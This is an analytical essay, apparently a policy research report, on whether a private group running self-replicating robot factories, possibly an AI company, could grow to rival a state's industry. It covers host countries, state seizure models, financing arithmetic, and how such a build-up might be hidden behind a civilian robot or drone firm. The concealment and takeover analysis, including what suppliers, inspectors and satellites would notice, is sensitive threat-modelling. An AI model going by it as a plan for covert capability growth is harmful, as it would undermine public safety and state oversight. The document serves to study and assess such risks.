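Starbase, Texas, is about as friendly to a company as a local government can be. Voters, most of them connected to the rocket company SpaceX, created the city in May 2025. SpaceX now wants to build a gas-fired power plant and computing centre there for an initial $24 billion, and has asked the city for a property tax break. *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that two of the three commissioners who will consider the request, including the mayor, work for SpaceX. The hearing is on 9 December.

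Even so, the city can waive only its own taxes and rules. Texas law limits such tax breaks to ten years and bars school districts, which usually collect the largest share of property tax, from granting them. The power plant also needs an air permit from the state. The city cannot create more land either, and the site covers 444 acres, less than a fifth of what the factory in the earlier permit example would need after ten doublings. SpaceX already faces resistance to growth on a smaller scale. *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas* (Leaños 2026) describes landowners and activists who worry about the effect on the environment. *Starbase says Boca Chica beach not part of potential land deal* (Garcia 2026) reports that a possible land deal with Texas then raised fears that the state would give up control of a public beach, though the city said the deal did not include the beach.

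A state can also take back the powers it gives a company town. In 1967 Florida gave Disney a district around its theme park site with its own building codes and utilities. After Disney criticised a state law on schools in 2022, legislators let the governor appoint the district's board.

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, had much wider powers on paper. This history comes from Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article campaigning against the zones. The Supreme Court struck down the first version of the scheme in October 2012. Congress removed four of the judges two months later and passed a similar law in 2013. The new law gave private zones autonomy over taxes, customs, courts, labour and policing, while the national government kept defence and foreign relations. Próspera opened almost seven years later with money from Silicon Valley funds, and was to give the state 12%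 of its tax revenue.

Congress repealed the law in April 2022, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. A factory that opened with Próspera in 2020 and doubled every year would have grown only about fourfold before the repeal. Próspera has stayed open, but *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) describes the zones as still "legally void". *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (Quintero, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the state's attorney filed a criminal complaint for treason and usurping public functions after Próspera swore in its own "civil prosecutor". Próspera responded by asking for talks, according to *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (El Heraldo, 2026).

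Próspera's main protection is an international arbitration claim for $10.7 billion, which El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) says is moving ahead despite the court rulings. The claim is worth more than a quarter of Honduras's yearly output, so the government has good reason to settle. Honduras also wants other investors. It rejoined ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, on 16 August after almost two years outside it, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026).

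Compensation would be a poor remedy for losing a self-replicating factory, though. Próspera filed its claim in December 2022, and the arbitrators did not plan to inspect the site until October 2026. If a government closed a factory that would have doubled every year, the group would miss four doublings in four years of waiting. Full payment for the original factory would then buy a sixteenth of what the group could have owned.

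### A rich partner and an arms customer

The Gulf states can provide the capital and electricity that Honduras lacks. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, covering ten square miles. The example factory in the last section, which starts at 100 megawatts, would need less electricity than that after five years of growth. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus, and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate the first part.

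The campus still depends on American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, with conditions on security and reporting. The Emirates had also promised to fund American data centres at least as large as those on their own soil. A group that moved to Abu Dhabi would therefore need approval from both the Emirati and American governments, even if it had moved to avoid American control.

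A group in Abu Dhabi would also get a powerful business partner in G42, whose chairman is the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother. Abu Dhabi is probably the best of the four hosts for starting quickly, but the group could hardly hide its plans from the state.

Russia set up the Alabuga zone in Tatarstan in 2005 for ordinary manufacturers, offering them low profit taxes, years without property tax and duty-free imports of equipment. Many Western companies left after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the zone became the main site for assembling Iranian-designed attack drones. It recruited workers from its own technical college and from Africa.

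State support has let the Alabuga zone grow very fast. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* (2026) cites a report in the German newspaper Bild that the site is expanding by more than 1,000 hectares. The Moscow Times' *В «Алабуге» строят подземные цеха для производства дронов* (2026) reports that builders are also adding underground workshops, estimated at 42,000 square metres so far. Yet Zoria's *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (2026) reports that the zone still assembles its drones with Chinese parts. If Russia cannot supply every part for a fairly simple drone, a smaller host is unlikely to supply every part for a robot factory.

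### When the factories become the host's

The host government controls the land, the border and the police. Its customs officers see every imported gearbox and chip, and its inspectors can enter the site. It can also ask for a share of the machines as rent, which would quickly change who owns the industry.

Suppose the factories double every year, the host takes a fixed share of all new machines the group makes, and it uses them to build factories of its own that grow equally fast. With a starting stock of 1 and a share s, the totals after t years are:

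Group: 2^((1 − s)t)

Host: 2^t − 2^((1 − s)t)

The host catches up with the group after 1/s years.

| Host's share of new machines | Host catches up after | Group's stock after ten years | Host's stock after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 512 | 512 |
| 20% | 5 years | 256 | 768 |
| 50% | 2 years | 32 | 992 |

A 20% share, comparable to an ordinary tax, leaves the host with three times as much industry as the group after a decade. This assumes that the host gets AI good enough to run its factories and reinvests everything. If it instead sells its machines abroad and spends the money on salaries, it won't catch up, although the group still grows more slowly than it would without the tax.

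A host could also leave the group alone for a while and seize everything later. Each year of waiting doubles the prize but adds some risk that the group becomes too strong to stop. Call that yearly risk p. If the factory is worth 1 today and losing control would do the government harm worth L, waiting another year pays when

2(1 − p) − Lp > 1

which means p must be below 1/(2 + L). If the government would lose nothing but the factory, L is zero and it should wait unless the risk exceeds 50%. If losing control would cost it eight times the factory's value, the limit is 10%. A government that feared being overthrown might put L at 98, in which case it should act once the risk passed 1%. The group could threaten to disable its machines, which would make them less valuable to seize, but a frightened government would still gain by shutting them down.

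These sums suggest that a host that understands the growth rate will either take a large share early or step in well before the group catches up. The danger for the host is noticing too late. A factory that starts at 1% of the size of the host's industry and doubles yearly overtakes it in under seven years, but stays below 10% for the first three.

A private project can become a state programme without being seized. The state might lend the money, supply the power, guard the site with soldiers and buy most of the output, while the original owners keep legal title. A good test is whether the group could refuse an order for weapons and continue operating. At Alabuga it clearly could not. In Abu Dhabi it probably couldn't either, because the state and its companies would control the power and much of the money. At Starbase the city could not force SpaceX to do anything, but the federal government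 can already compel American companies to put defence orders first. If the group could not refuse, an assessor should count the build-up as the host's, even if a private company formally owns the factories.

On Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. One likely reason is that they can override landowners, councils and courts, and so approve a factory in days. This power is also a drawback for a private group, because the ruler could ignore the courts and seize its factory. Host governments with independent courts make more reliable promises but usually take longer to grant permission.

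### Pressure from other countries

Moving abroad does not free a group from the laws of the countries that supply it. American export rules cover many chips made elsewhere with American technology, and they can cover AI models too. Binder notes that in 2026 the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release. A group that rented its AI from an American company could suddenly lose the software that ran its robots. A group with its own model and servers would keep working, but would have trouble buying the servers for its next doubling.

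Sanctions can fail when another large supplier refuses to join them. The United States sanctioned Russia's Alabuga zone in February 2024, but the zone kept expanding with parts from China. A small host country would have less to offer such a supplier than Russia does, and the supplier could stop deliveries whenever its government became worried about the factories.

The same zone needs military protection. In April 2024 Ukraine hit it, more than 1,000 km from the front, with a light aircraft converted into a drone. Russia now has 33 air-defence positions around Alabuga, and Ukraine has not tried to attack the drone production for over a year, according to RFE/RL's *Россия укрепляет ПВО вокруг ОЭЗ "Алабуга", где производят дроны*. Honduras could not offer comparable protection. Even Abu Dhabi's main port lies inside the Strait of Hormuz, which war closed in 2026, so the group might be unable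 to import heavy machinery during a conflict it had no part in.

Other states might attack the factories before they produce weapons. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, before either country had a nuclear weapon. A robot factory is harder to judge because it has so many peaceful uses, which could delay an attack. But the host would have to persuade its neighbours that the factory was harmless, even though it hoped the factory would make it much stronger.

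### Why a host might still protect the group

A government in serious danger might accept the risk of hosting a group that could overthrow it. Suppose it faces a 20% chance of conquest each year, and the group's weapons would cut that to 5%. If its leaders consider being overthrown by the group as bad as being conquered, they should protect the group as long as the chance of an overthrow stays below about 15% a year. This is the most plausible reason for a government to shelter a group it cannot fully control, but it would also place the factories in a country that somebody already wants to attack.

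Leaders might otherwise protect the group because they personally own part of it, or because they hold something it needs, such as the only port or gas field. Both arrangements can last for years but become less reliable as the group grows, since it can eventually build its own port or find other partners.

Hosts also make mistakes, and a private company can overpower its host even after the host has tried to stop it. In 1717 the Mughal emperor confirmed the English East India Company's right to trade in Bengal free of customs duties. The company fortified its base at Calcutta. Alarmed by this and by the company's abuse of its trading privileges, the ruler of Bengal captured the town in 1756. The company retook it the next year, conspired with one of the ruler's commanders and defeated the ruler at Plassey. By 1765 it was collecting Bengal's taxes. But the company had been trading in Bengal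 for more than a century, and Royal Navy warships and a British army regiment helped it to recover Calcutta.

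## Counting the doublings from a private start to a state's capacity

A small group starts with far less industry than a state. The number of times it has to double to catch up is

doublings needed = log₂(target / seed)

where log₂ of a number is how many doublings it takes to get there from 1. The target is the state's stock of machinery and buildings, the seed is the group's, and both are in dollars. American manufacturers own $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which is 540 times a $10 billion seed. Nine doublings multiply the seed by 512, so the group needs slightly more than nine. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the total time:

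| Seed | Doublings to $5.4 trillion | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 12.4 | 12.4 years | 6.2 years | 2.1 years |
| $10 billion | 9.1 | 9.1 years | 4.5 years | 1.5 years |
| $100 billion | 5.8 | 5.8 years | 2.9 years | 1 year |

The 12-month column is closest to the estimates for today's production methods, and the two-month column would require technology that nobody has yet. All the figures assume that the group reinvests everything, loses nothing and starts with working factories. They also assume that the state's capacity stays fixed, although states would be automating too.

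### Choosing the target

The $5.4 trillion covers only manufacturing. In Binder's tables, all the capital that American industry depends on, including mines and power stations, comes to $34 trillion, so matching it would take any seed 2.7 more doublings. A smaller state is much easier to match. Poland's manufacturers add roughly $130 billion of value a year, and if they need as much capital per dollar of value added as American manufacturers do, they own about $270 billion of capital.

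A group might instead aim only for enough arms production to matter in a war. In 2025 Ukraine's government put the capacity of its arms industry at about $35 billion a year. American manufacturers own roughly 75 cents of plant for each dollar of yearly sales. At that ratio, Ukraine's arms plants would be worth about $26 billion.

| Target | Value | Doublings from $1 billion | From $10 billion | From $100 billion |
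|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the capital in Binder's tables | $34 trillion | 15.1 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| American manufacturing | $5.4 trillion | 12.4 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Polish manufacturing | $270 billion | 8.1 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Ukraine's arms industry | $26 billion | 4.7 | 1.4 | None |

The last row is the easiest to misuse because it covers only one industry of a state at war. Ukraine's arms makers buy steel, explosives and electronics from other companies and countries, and an army uses what they make. A group with $26 billion of drone factories would match that industry but would not have the suppliers or the soldiers.

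A group that matched a nuclear-armed state's factories would still be unable to coerce it. In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, replied that a big enough economic lead would eventually bring technology that could remove this threat, but he called this argument more speculative.

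An estimate goes wrong if it calculates how long the group would take to reach a small target, then claims the group would rival a great power. A short total time with no dollar figure for the state's capacity is a sign of this mistake.

### Why speed matters more than the starting sum

Ten times as much seed money saves 3.3 doublings, whether the group goes from $1 billion to $10 billion or from $10 billion to $100 billion. With a $1 billion seed, shortening the doubling time from 12 months to just under nine saves as much time as raising another $9 billion. Small errors in the doubling time therefore have a large effect on how much seed money the group needs. If it turns out to be 14 months instead of 12, the group would have needed $3.4 billion at the start, instead of $1 billion, to finish on the original date.

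The starting sum matters much more if the group has a deadline. A group that starts with ten times the money has ten times the industry on any date. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production, which is a large advantage for a country but a very small one for a small company. To reach $5.4 trillion within two years, a group that doubles yearly must start with $1.35 trillion. A group that doubles every six months needs about $340 billion, and one that doubles every two months needs only $1.3 billion.

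### Adding money every year

The group could also keep adding money from another business. If it owns K dollars of machinery that grows at the rate g, and it adds I dollars a year, then dK/dt = gK + I. Starting from K₀, it has

K(T) = K₀·exp(gT) + (I/g)(exp(gT) − 1)

after T years. Suppose it has no seed, receives $30 billion a year and doubles its machinery yearly, so that g is 0.693. Then I/g is $43 billion, and the group reaches $5.4 trillion when exp(gT) is about 126, after seven years. It will have put in $209 billion, or 4% of what it owns.

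Half of the final stock comes from the first year's $30 billion, a quarter from the second year's and an eighth from the third's. If the money stopped after three years, the group would reach its target only ten weeks late. Even $30 billion a year forever would be worth no more to the group than $43 billion on the first day.

| Money added each year | Doubling every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 6 months |
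|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 18.6 years | 10.3 years | 5.6 years |
| $30 billion | 12 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| $300 billion | 5.7 years | 3.8 years | 2.3 years |

Binder's model of an investor-funded sector follows the same pattern. With an investment of 0.1% of American output, also about $30 billion a year, the sector takes about twelve years instead of seven to double the country's total output, mainly because it has to match the whole economy and not only manufacturing. Investing 13%, which is 130 times as much or about seven doublings, saves about seven years.

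### Where the money could come from

The strongest claim rules out outside capital, so the money has to come from the group's own sales or its members' wealth. AI companies have the fastest-growing sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter, 12 times as much as a year earlier. But its expenses were $17.5 billion, which left nothing to invest. Without stock-based pay and some unusual charitable charges, it would have kept 15% of its revenue, or roughly $10 billion a year. If it invested that amount every year in factories that doubled yearly, they would reach $5.4 trillion in eight and a half years.

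Anthropic has already promised far more than this to its suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) describes $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. The company expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, against annualised revenue of $81 billion. The computing would contribute little to a seed, because data centres make up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

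The company could draw on its reserves instead. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. It then raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, after SpaceX raised $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Companies can assemble seeds of $10 billion to $100 billion, but the money from both share sales came from capital markets, which a group could do without according to the claim.

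Tesla has less money but more of the right factories. It held $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and had spent $4.7 billion on plant and equipment during the quarter (苏, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, 2026). It still had $1.5 billion left over because it spent far less on AI and robotics than Wall Street expected (KSL, *Tesla posts surprise positive cash flow on lower-than-expected AI spending*, 2026). Its business therefore brought in about $6.3 billion that quarter before those investments, or $25 billion a year. If Tesla put its savings and all of this income into factories that doubled yearly, it would pass $5.4 trillion in about six years, though it would have to stop investing in its car business.

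Robot sales cannot yet pay for much. At UBTECH's price of about $90,000 per humanoid and a 20% profit margin, which is generous for a new product, a company would have to sell about 55,000 robots to make $1 billion in profit. That is more than three times as many humanoids as the world made in 2025.

Some founders are rich enough to pay for the seed themselves. Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, puts Musk's fortune above $1 trillion in October. Most of it is in shares, though. His SpaceX stake alone was worth about $866 billion in June, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX IPO makes Elon Musk the world’s first trillionaire* (2026). To raise $30 billion after American federal tax, a founder whose shares had cost almost nothing would have to sell about $39 billion of them. The heads of listed companies must report such sales within two business days. When Musk sold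 more than $20 billion of Tesla shares in 2022, largely to pay for Twitter, the sales appeared in public filings. A founder could borrow against his shares instead, but the lenders would want to know about his finances, and companies must disclose how many shares their directors have pledged.

Listed companies also have to publish their accounts. Tesla released its results on 21 October 2026, and the next day Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*, reported that the detailed filing had lowered the company's planned capital spending for the year from over $25 billion to over $20 billion. The $5 billion difference is half the middle seed in the first table. Published totals do not show what each machine is for, but they make it hard to spend billions on an unexplained project.

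American private companies can keep their accounts from the public, but not from tax officials, banks and investors. Jeff Bezos could probably have funded his industrial AI company Prometheus alone, but it raised $12 billion from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation*. A seed of $1 billion to $10 billion could plausibly come from private wealth, since several dozen people could afford it. A $100 billion seed would almost certainly need investors or share sales that the whole market would notice.

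### The cost of selling output or making weapons

The group grows more slowly if it doesn't reinvest all its output. If it reinvests half, Binder's doubling time is 20 months, so the group would need 15 years to grow from $10 billion to $5.4 trillion, twice as long as if it reinvested everything.

Selling goods is not a pure loss, because the group can use the money to buy parts for its next factory. Suppose bought-in parts make up a share b of each copy's value, and the group's goods sell for p times what the same factory time would be worth to it in new machinery. The doubling time is then multiplied by

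(1 − b) + b/p

If b is 30% and the goods sell for full value, p is 1 and the doubling time stays the same. If they sell for half their value, p is 0.5 and each doubling takes 30% longer. A group could easily be in this position if its factories are good at making machine tools but poor at making anything the public wants.

Software sales avoid the problem because they use almost no factory time. In the discussion of Forethought's essay, one commenter expects a company with a large lead in AI to sell "cash cow" products such as software, games and drugs, and to spend the proceeds on raw materials and labour until its robot economy can sustain itself. This is the most plausible way to finance a build-up without investors, provided that rivals with similar AI don't drive down the prices of those products first.

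Weapons bring in nothing unless the group sells them, so the best time to make them is at the end. Take a group with $10 billion of machinery that doubles yearly and compare two plans over eight years:

| Plan | Weapons made | Machinery after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Half of output goes to weapons throughout | $150 billion | $160 billion |
| Seven years of growth, then one year of weapons | $887 billion | $1,280 billion |

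Economists call the general result the turnpike theorem, because the economy behaves like a driver who detours to a motorway and leaves it only near the destination. The second plan produces six times as many weapons but leaves the group unarmed for seven years. It also assumes that machine-tool factories can switch to weapons immediately. A group that expects an attack would have to arm earlier and accept slower growth.

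### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the whole seed as machinery that is already copying itself, but part of the money goes on land, legal work and designs that fail. If two fifths of a $10 billion seed is spent on these, the group starts with $6 billion of machinery and needs another 0.7 doublings. It also has to open its first site, which takes about 15 months in an existing plant or 45 on bare land. Fires, faulty batches and broken prototypes destroy machinery too, beyond the ordinary wear that Binder's growth rates already include. The next table adds these corrections one at a time, with illustrative sizes, for a group that would otherwise double its machinery every year.

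| Correction added | Time from $10 billion to $5.4 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1 years |
| Two fifths of the seed produces no working machinery | 9.8 years |
| Accidents and failures destroy a tenth of the machinery each year | 11.6 years |
| The group buys 30% of each copy with goods sold at half their value | 15.9 years |
| The first site takes 45 months to open | 19.7 years |

None of these corrections is extreme, but together they more than double the time. The time taken to open the first site matters most when growth is fast. A group that doubled its capacity every two months would need only a year and a half to grow, but almost four years to open a factory on bare land.

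Suppliers also limit growth, because the group's orders double along with its factories. If the group starts with a $10 billion seed and buys 30% of each copy from suppliers, it spends $3 billion on parts in the first year. It spends $24 billion in the fourth year, more than the roughly $20 billion Tesla plans to invest in total this year, and $768 billion in the ninth. If suppliers could sell it at most $50 billion of parts a year after five years of growth, and that limit rose by 20% annually, the group would take about 15 years instead of nine to reach $5.4 trillion, even without the corrections in the table.

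Important suppliers could also demand a share of the profits. In the same discussion, Davidson argued that companies such as ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the chip manufacturer TSMC would have a strong bargaining position because they could wait a few months and work with a rival if the leading AI company offered too little. A commenter replied that a company with far better AI could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson thought this would still take many months, since ASML built its factories from years of its suppliers' output. The delay alone could use up a six-month lead.

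### The trillion-dollar company

Forethought's scenario of nine monthly doublings, from $1 trillion to $512 trillion, has by far the fastest growth and the largest seed that anyone has proposed for a single company. Davidson bet against it because he expected machinery to double about once a year when AI first became able to do people's cognitive work. A commenter asked why he had used that initial rate, since the company's AI would keep improving. The commenter added that an initial doubling time of 2.4 months would be enough to match the scenario if the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of the stock of machinery.

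The arithmetic is right. If the growth rate rises smoothly from g₀ = 0.29 a month, the company grows 512-fold in (3/g₀)(1 − 1/8), or about nine months. But by then its machinery would be doubling every nine days, far too fast for any factory people know how to build.

Davidson said he had been considering a case where everyone else gets equally good AI. If the rest of the world still had more machinery than the company, the rest of the world's next doubling would produce more machines than the company had ever made, so it would learn more from making them and then grow faster. But he accepted that smarter AI might learn more from each machine. The company would also build nine generations one after another and could improve each one, while the rest of the world would build one large generation at once. He concluded that the company's lead should be counted from when AI software stops improving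 rapidly, which gives the company better AI and more time for experiments with robots.

He also made the other assumptions less generous. In the most plausible version, he wrote, the company might have a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double in number monthly at first and then faster. He still bet against the company outgrowing the world, though he thought it more likely than before.

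Even if the company's $250 billion of machinery doubled every month, it would grow to only $16 trillion by the end of a six-month lead, or 4% of the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. But the company would pass American manufacturing's $5.4 trillion after four and a half months. If its machinery doubled once a year instead, it would have about $350 billion when its lead ran out and would need almost four more years to reach $5.4 trillion.

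## Asking whether civilian robot and drone firms could hide it

A group could try to hide its factories, but that gets harder each time they double. It is easier to run them openly as a robot company and hide only what the robots are for, at least until the robots need weapons.

### What outsiders could see

Suppose a group starts with 1,000 tonnes of machinery, including 1,000 robots. Its factory covers 100,000 square feet, draws 5 megawatts and still needs 20 people. Each tonne of new machinery requires 1.5 tonnes of deliveries, which arrive in 20-tonne truckloads.

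| Doublings completed | Robots | Floor space (square feet) | Power | Truckloads a day | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 800,000 | 40 MW | 1 | 160 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 3.2 million | 160 MW | 3 | 640 |
| 8 | 256,000 | 26 million | 1,280 MW | 26 | 5,120 |
| 10 | 1 million | 102 million | 5,120 MW | 105 | 20,480 |

After five doublings, the factory would be the size of Ford's plant in Louisville. The neighbours and the utility would know it well, but its size alone would not be suspicious. After eight doublings, the group would fill eight factories of that size and use more power than xAI's permanent power plant in Southaven can generate. Satellite images would show the roofs, roads and power equipment, but not the machines inside.

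Automation removes many possible witnesses. A car plant as large as Louisville's employs thousands of people, while this group employs 640. But its suppliers still know what they sold, and the eighth doubling alone needs a quarter of the world's planetary reducers.

The group could therefore plausibly hide the site itself for perhaps three doublings. If the original factory is worth $200 million, the group would own $1.6 billion of industry by that point, about a sixteenth of the value of Ukraine's arms plants.

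### Why an open company attracts less suspicion

A lawful robot company has an innocent explanation for everything in the table, because it needs land, power and gearboxes to make robots. Inspectors who visit its declared factory find the lathes and robot arms they would expect, without the immediate evidence of concealment that an undeclared factory provides.

The argument is good because most signs of a build-up are also signs of a successful business. Suppose one in 1,000 fast-growing robot companies secretly plans to arm itself. If every company with such a plan buys thermal cameras, and a fifth of the honest ones do too, the purchase raises the chance of a secret plan to only one in 200. Buying explosives without a defence contract is much stronger evidence. If half of the companies with a secret plan do so, and only one in 10,000 honest companies does, the purchase raises the chance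 to 83%.

But a company that operates openly needs sales that look normal for its size. After five doublings the group would have $6.4 billion of plant, and an ordinary American manufacturer with that much plant would sell about $8.5 billion of goods a year. If the group puts everything into growth, it sells almost nothing, and auditors, lenders and tax officials will ask why. If it sells half its output to look ordinary, five doublings take more than eight years.

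A robot maker has a better excuse than most firms for keeping what it builds, since it can say that it needs the robots in its own factories. Tesla already keeps most of its Optimus robots. Even so, a robot maker's rivals will buy and take apart any robots it sells, and they will try to hire its engineers.

Some accounts of a secret build-up count the same robots twice, once as sales that fund the firm and once as factory machinery that keeps doubling. An assessor can catch this by asking for yearly output, sales and additions to the factory, and checking that sales and additions add up to output.

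### What separates a civilian robot from a military one

A military robot usually has a weapon, a radio link that resists jamming, targeting software, and a certificate showing that it passed an army's tests. Its body and motors may be the same as a civilian robot's. FDD (2026), a Washington security think tank, also points to advanced sensors, backup communications and the ability to carry heavy payloads on long flights.

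Regulators have trouble separating civilian from military equipment. In July, the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), proposed seven categories of "military-grade" drone equipment. EconoTimes' *China Will Require Export Licenses for Certain Legged Robots Dec. 29* (2026) lists China's thresholds for exports of legged robots. Any one of the features below would be enough, yet all of them have civilian uses.

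| Feature | Where it counts as sensitive | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Drone weighs 55 pounds or more at take-off | FCC proposal | Delivering cargo |
| Drone has a thermal camera | FCC proposal | Finding missing people |
| Drone maps with lasers (lidar) | FCC proposal | Surveying land |
| Drones fly in coordinated formation | FCC proposal | Light shows |
| Legged robot weighs 80 kg or more with battery and load | Chinese export rules | Carrying tools |
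| Legged robot has a radio or satellite link | Chinese export rules | Working at remote sites |
| Legged robot can climb 30 cm or more | Chinese export rules | Crossing rubble |

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warns that the American definition is broad enough to cover purely commercial drones. China's rules, by contrast, exempt two-legged robots that cannot be joined into a controlled machine, so the hardware limits do not apply to most humanoids. The rules do cover software designed for legged robots of every kind.

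Certification is the least important difference for a group that wants to arm itself, because it delays sales to an army but the group can use weapons that no army has approved. Targeting software might not take long either, since the claim already depends on AI good enough to run factories. Explosives are a greater obstacle. Putting one kilogram on each of 100,000 drones would take 100 tonnes, and a robot company has no ordinary reason to buy that much. American officials must inspect every explosives licensee at least once every three years.

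### How long conversion has taken

Ukraine is the fastest large example. Its first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, came from hobby racing. Volunteers were arming them within months of Russia's 2022 invasion. Denain and Rivière note that production began in artisan workshops, without traditional factories, and grew to more than 2 million a year. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* reports an estimate of 8 to 9 million for 2026. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 President Zelensky put total drone output at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million.

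*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency rose to almost 3.7 times the previous year's level, which is an increase of almost 270%, not the 370% in the headline. At that pace, deliveries double about every six and a half months, faster than the one-year doubling time for automated industry.

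This is strong evidence that small workshops can turn civilian technology into large numbers of weapons, but weak evidence for self-replicating factories. The workshops assemble motors, batteries and electronics that other companies make, many of them in China, and even a workshop that makes 1,000 drones a month cannot make another workshop. The makers also did not have to hide from their own government, which was their main customer. A group could become dangerous by making weapons this way long before it rivalled a state's industry, so an assessor should judge the two risks separately.

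Germany's rearmament between the world wars shows what a state could hide behind civilian companies. The Treaty of Versailles banned a German air force, so the army secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union from 1925. After 1933, Hitler's government expanded the aircraft industry under cover of civil aviation. Aircraft production rose from 36 in 1932 to 1,968 in 1934, and the industry's workforce grew from about 4,000 to more than 50,000. Junkers first flew its three-engined Ju 52 airliner in 1932 and was delivering a bomber version by 1934. It was a mediocre bomber, and purpose-built designs soon replaced it.

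News of Germany's secret rearmament leaked repeatedly, and foreign governments mostly knew enough to act but chose not to. The *Manchester Guardian* reported on Germany's military cooperation with the Soviet Union in December 1926, and the German magazine *Die Weltbühne* wrote about secret military aviation in 1929. Britain announced an expansion of its own air force in July 1934, eight months before Germany admitted having one.

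A private group would be in a weaker position than the German state, which paid for the aircraft, controlled the police and in 1931 convicted the magazine's editor of betraying military secrets. A company can do none of this without a host government that protects it. The rapid expansion also stayed officially secret for only about two years. A factory that doubled yearly would grow fourfold in that time.

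Legged robots have been much slower to convert to military use than drones. Foundation, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, first offered its humanoids for factories and warehouses, then turned to defence in 2025. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that at least two employees quit over the change. In July, a visitor watched one of the robots try to load mortar shells, and it had not finished after 15 minutes. A robotics professor at Berkeley told the outlet that the technology was a decade or more behind what the market expects. That may be too pessimistic given how quickly AI is improving, but the company clearly did not have a working robot soldier a year after changing direction.

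Foundation exaggerated its military work instead of hiding it. Semafor reported a $24 million Pentagon deal and tests in Ukraine. Focal News found no such contract in federal spending records, only four contracts held by a subsidiary and worth $3.22 million in total. A journalist who travelled with the team said the robots never crossed the Ukrainian border. Public records made the claims easy to check, but they would help less with a company that armed its robots without selling them to anyone.

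Armies are also still working out what humanoids are good for. *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) describes a contest held to find out. In December the US Air Force awarded Asylon about $2 million to add Digit, a civilian humanoid made by Agility, to the robots that inspect aircraft at a base in Georgia. *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) argues that the Air Force mainly wants the software, which should let one person supervise five or more robots. If it works, that software would be as useful in combat as in a hangar. China may be further along, since footage shows a robot from the state-owned arms maker Norinco crawling under barbed wire and dropping a mock explosive charge (*China tech war expands to humanoid robots*, 2026).

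### How governments treat robot makers now

Governments already treat civilian robot makers as a security matter. On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added 65 entities to its list of Chinese military companies, including the robot maker Unitree, the drone maker Autel and the sensor maker RoboSense. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Pentagon has been barred from buying directly from listed companies since 30 June, and that a year later the ban will extend to other companies' products that contain their goods. The paper adds that a listing is a warning to exporters to check whether American rules forbid a sale, and that it makes later limits on investors more likely.

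The FCC put foreign-made drones on its list of security risks in December 2025 and added foreign-made advanced robots in July 2026. Its fact sheet defines these as mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds (FCC, 2026). New models need an exemption from the Pentagon to get the approval required for sale in the United States. To apply for one, a company must disclose its ownership, investors, suppliers and manufacturing, according to the law firm Fenwick (2026). Unitree had to warn investors about the restrictions in the prospectus for its share sale (Ma, 2026, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*).

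China's export controls on certain legged robots take effect on 29 December. The commerce ministry says these items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal (Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026)). The controls also cover powerful joints designed for these robots and software that coordinates robots through the cloud. Exporters whose products fall just below a licensing threshold must state the exact specifications on the customs form, so officials would learn about many purchases that need no licence.

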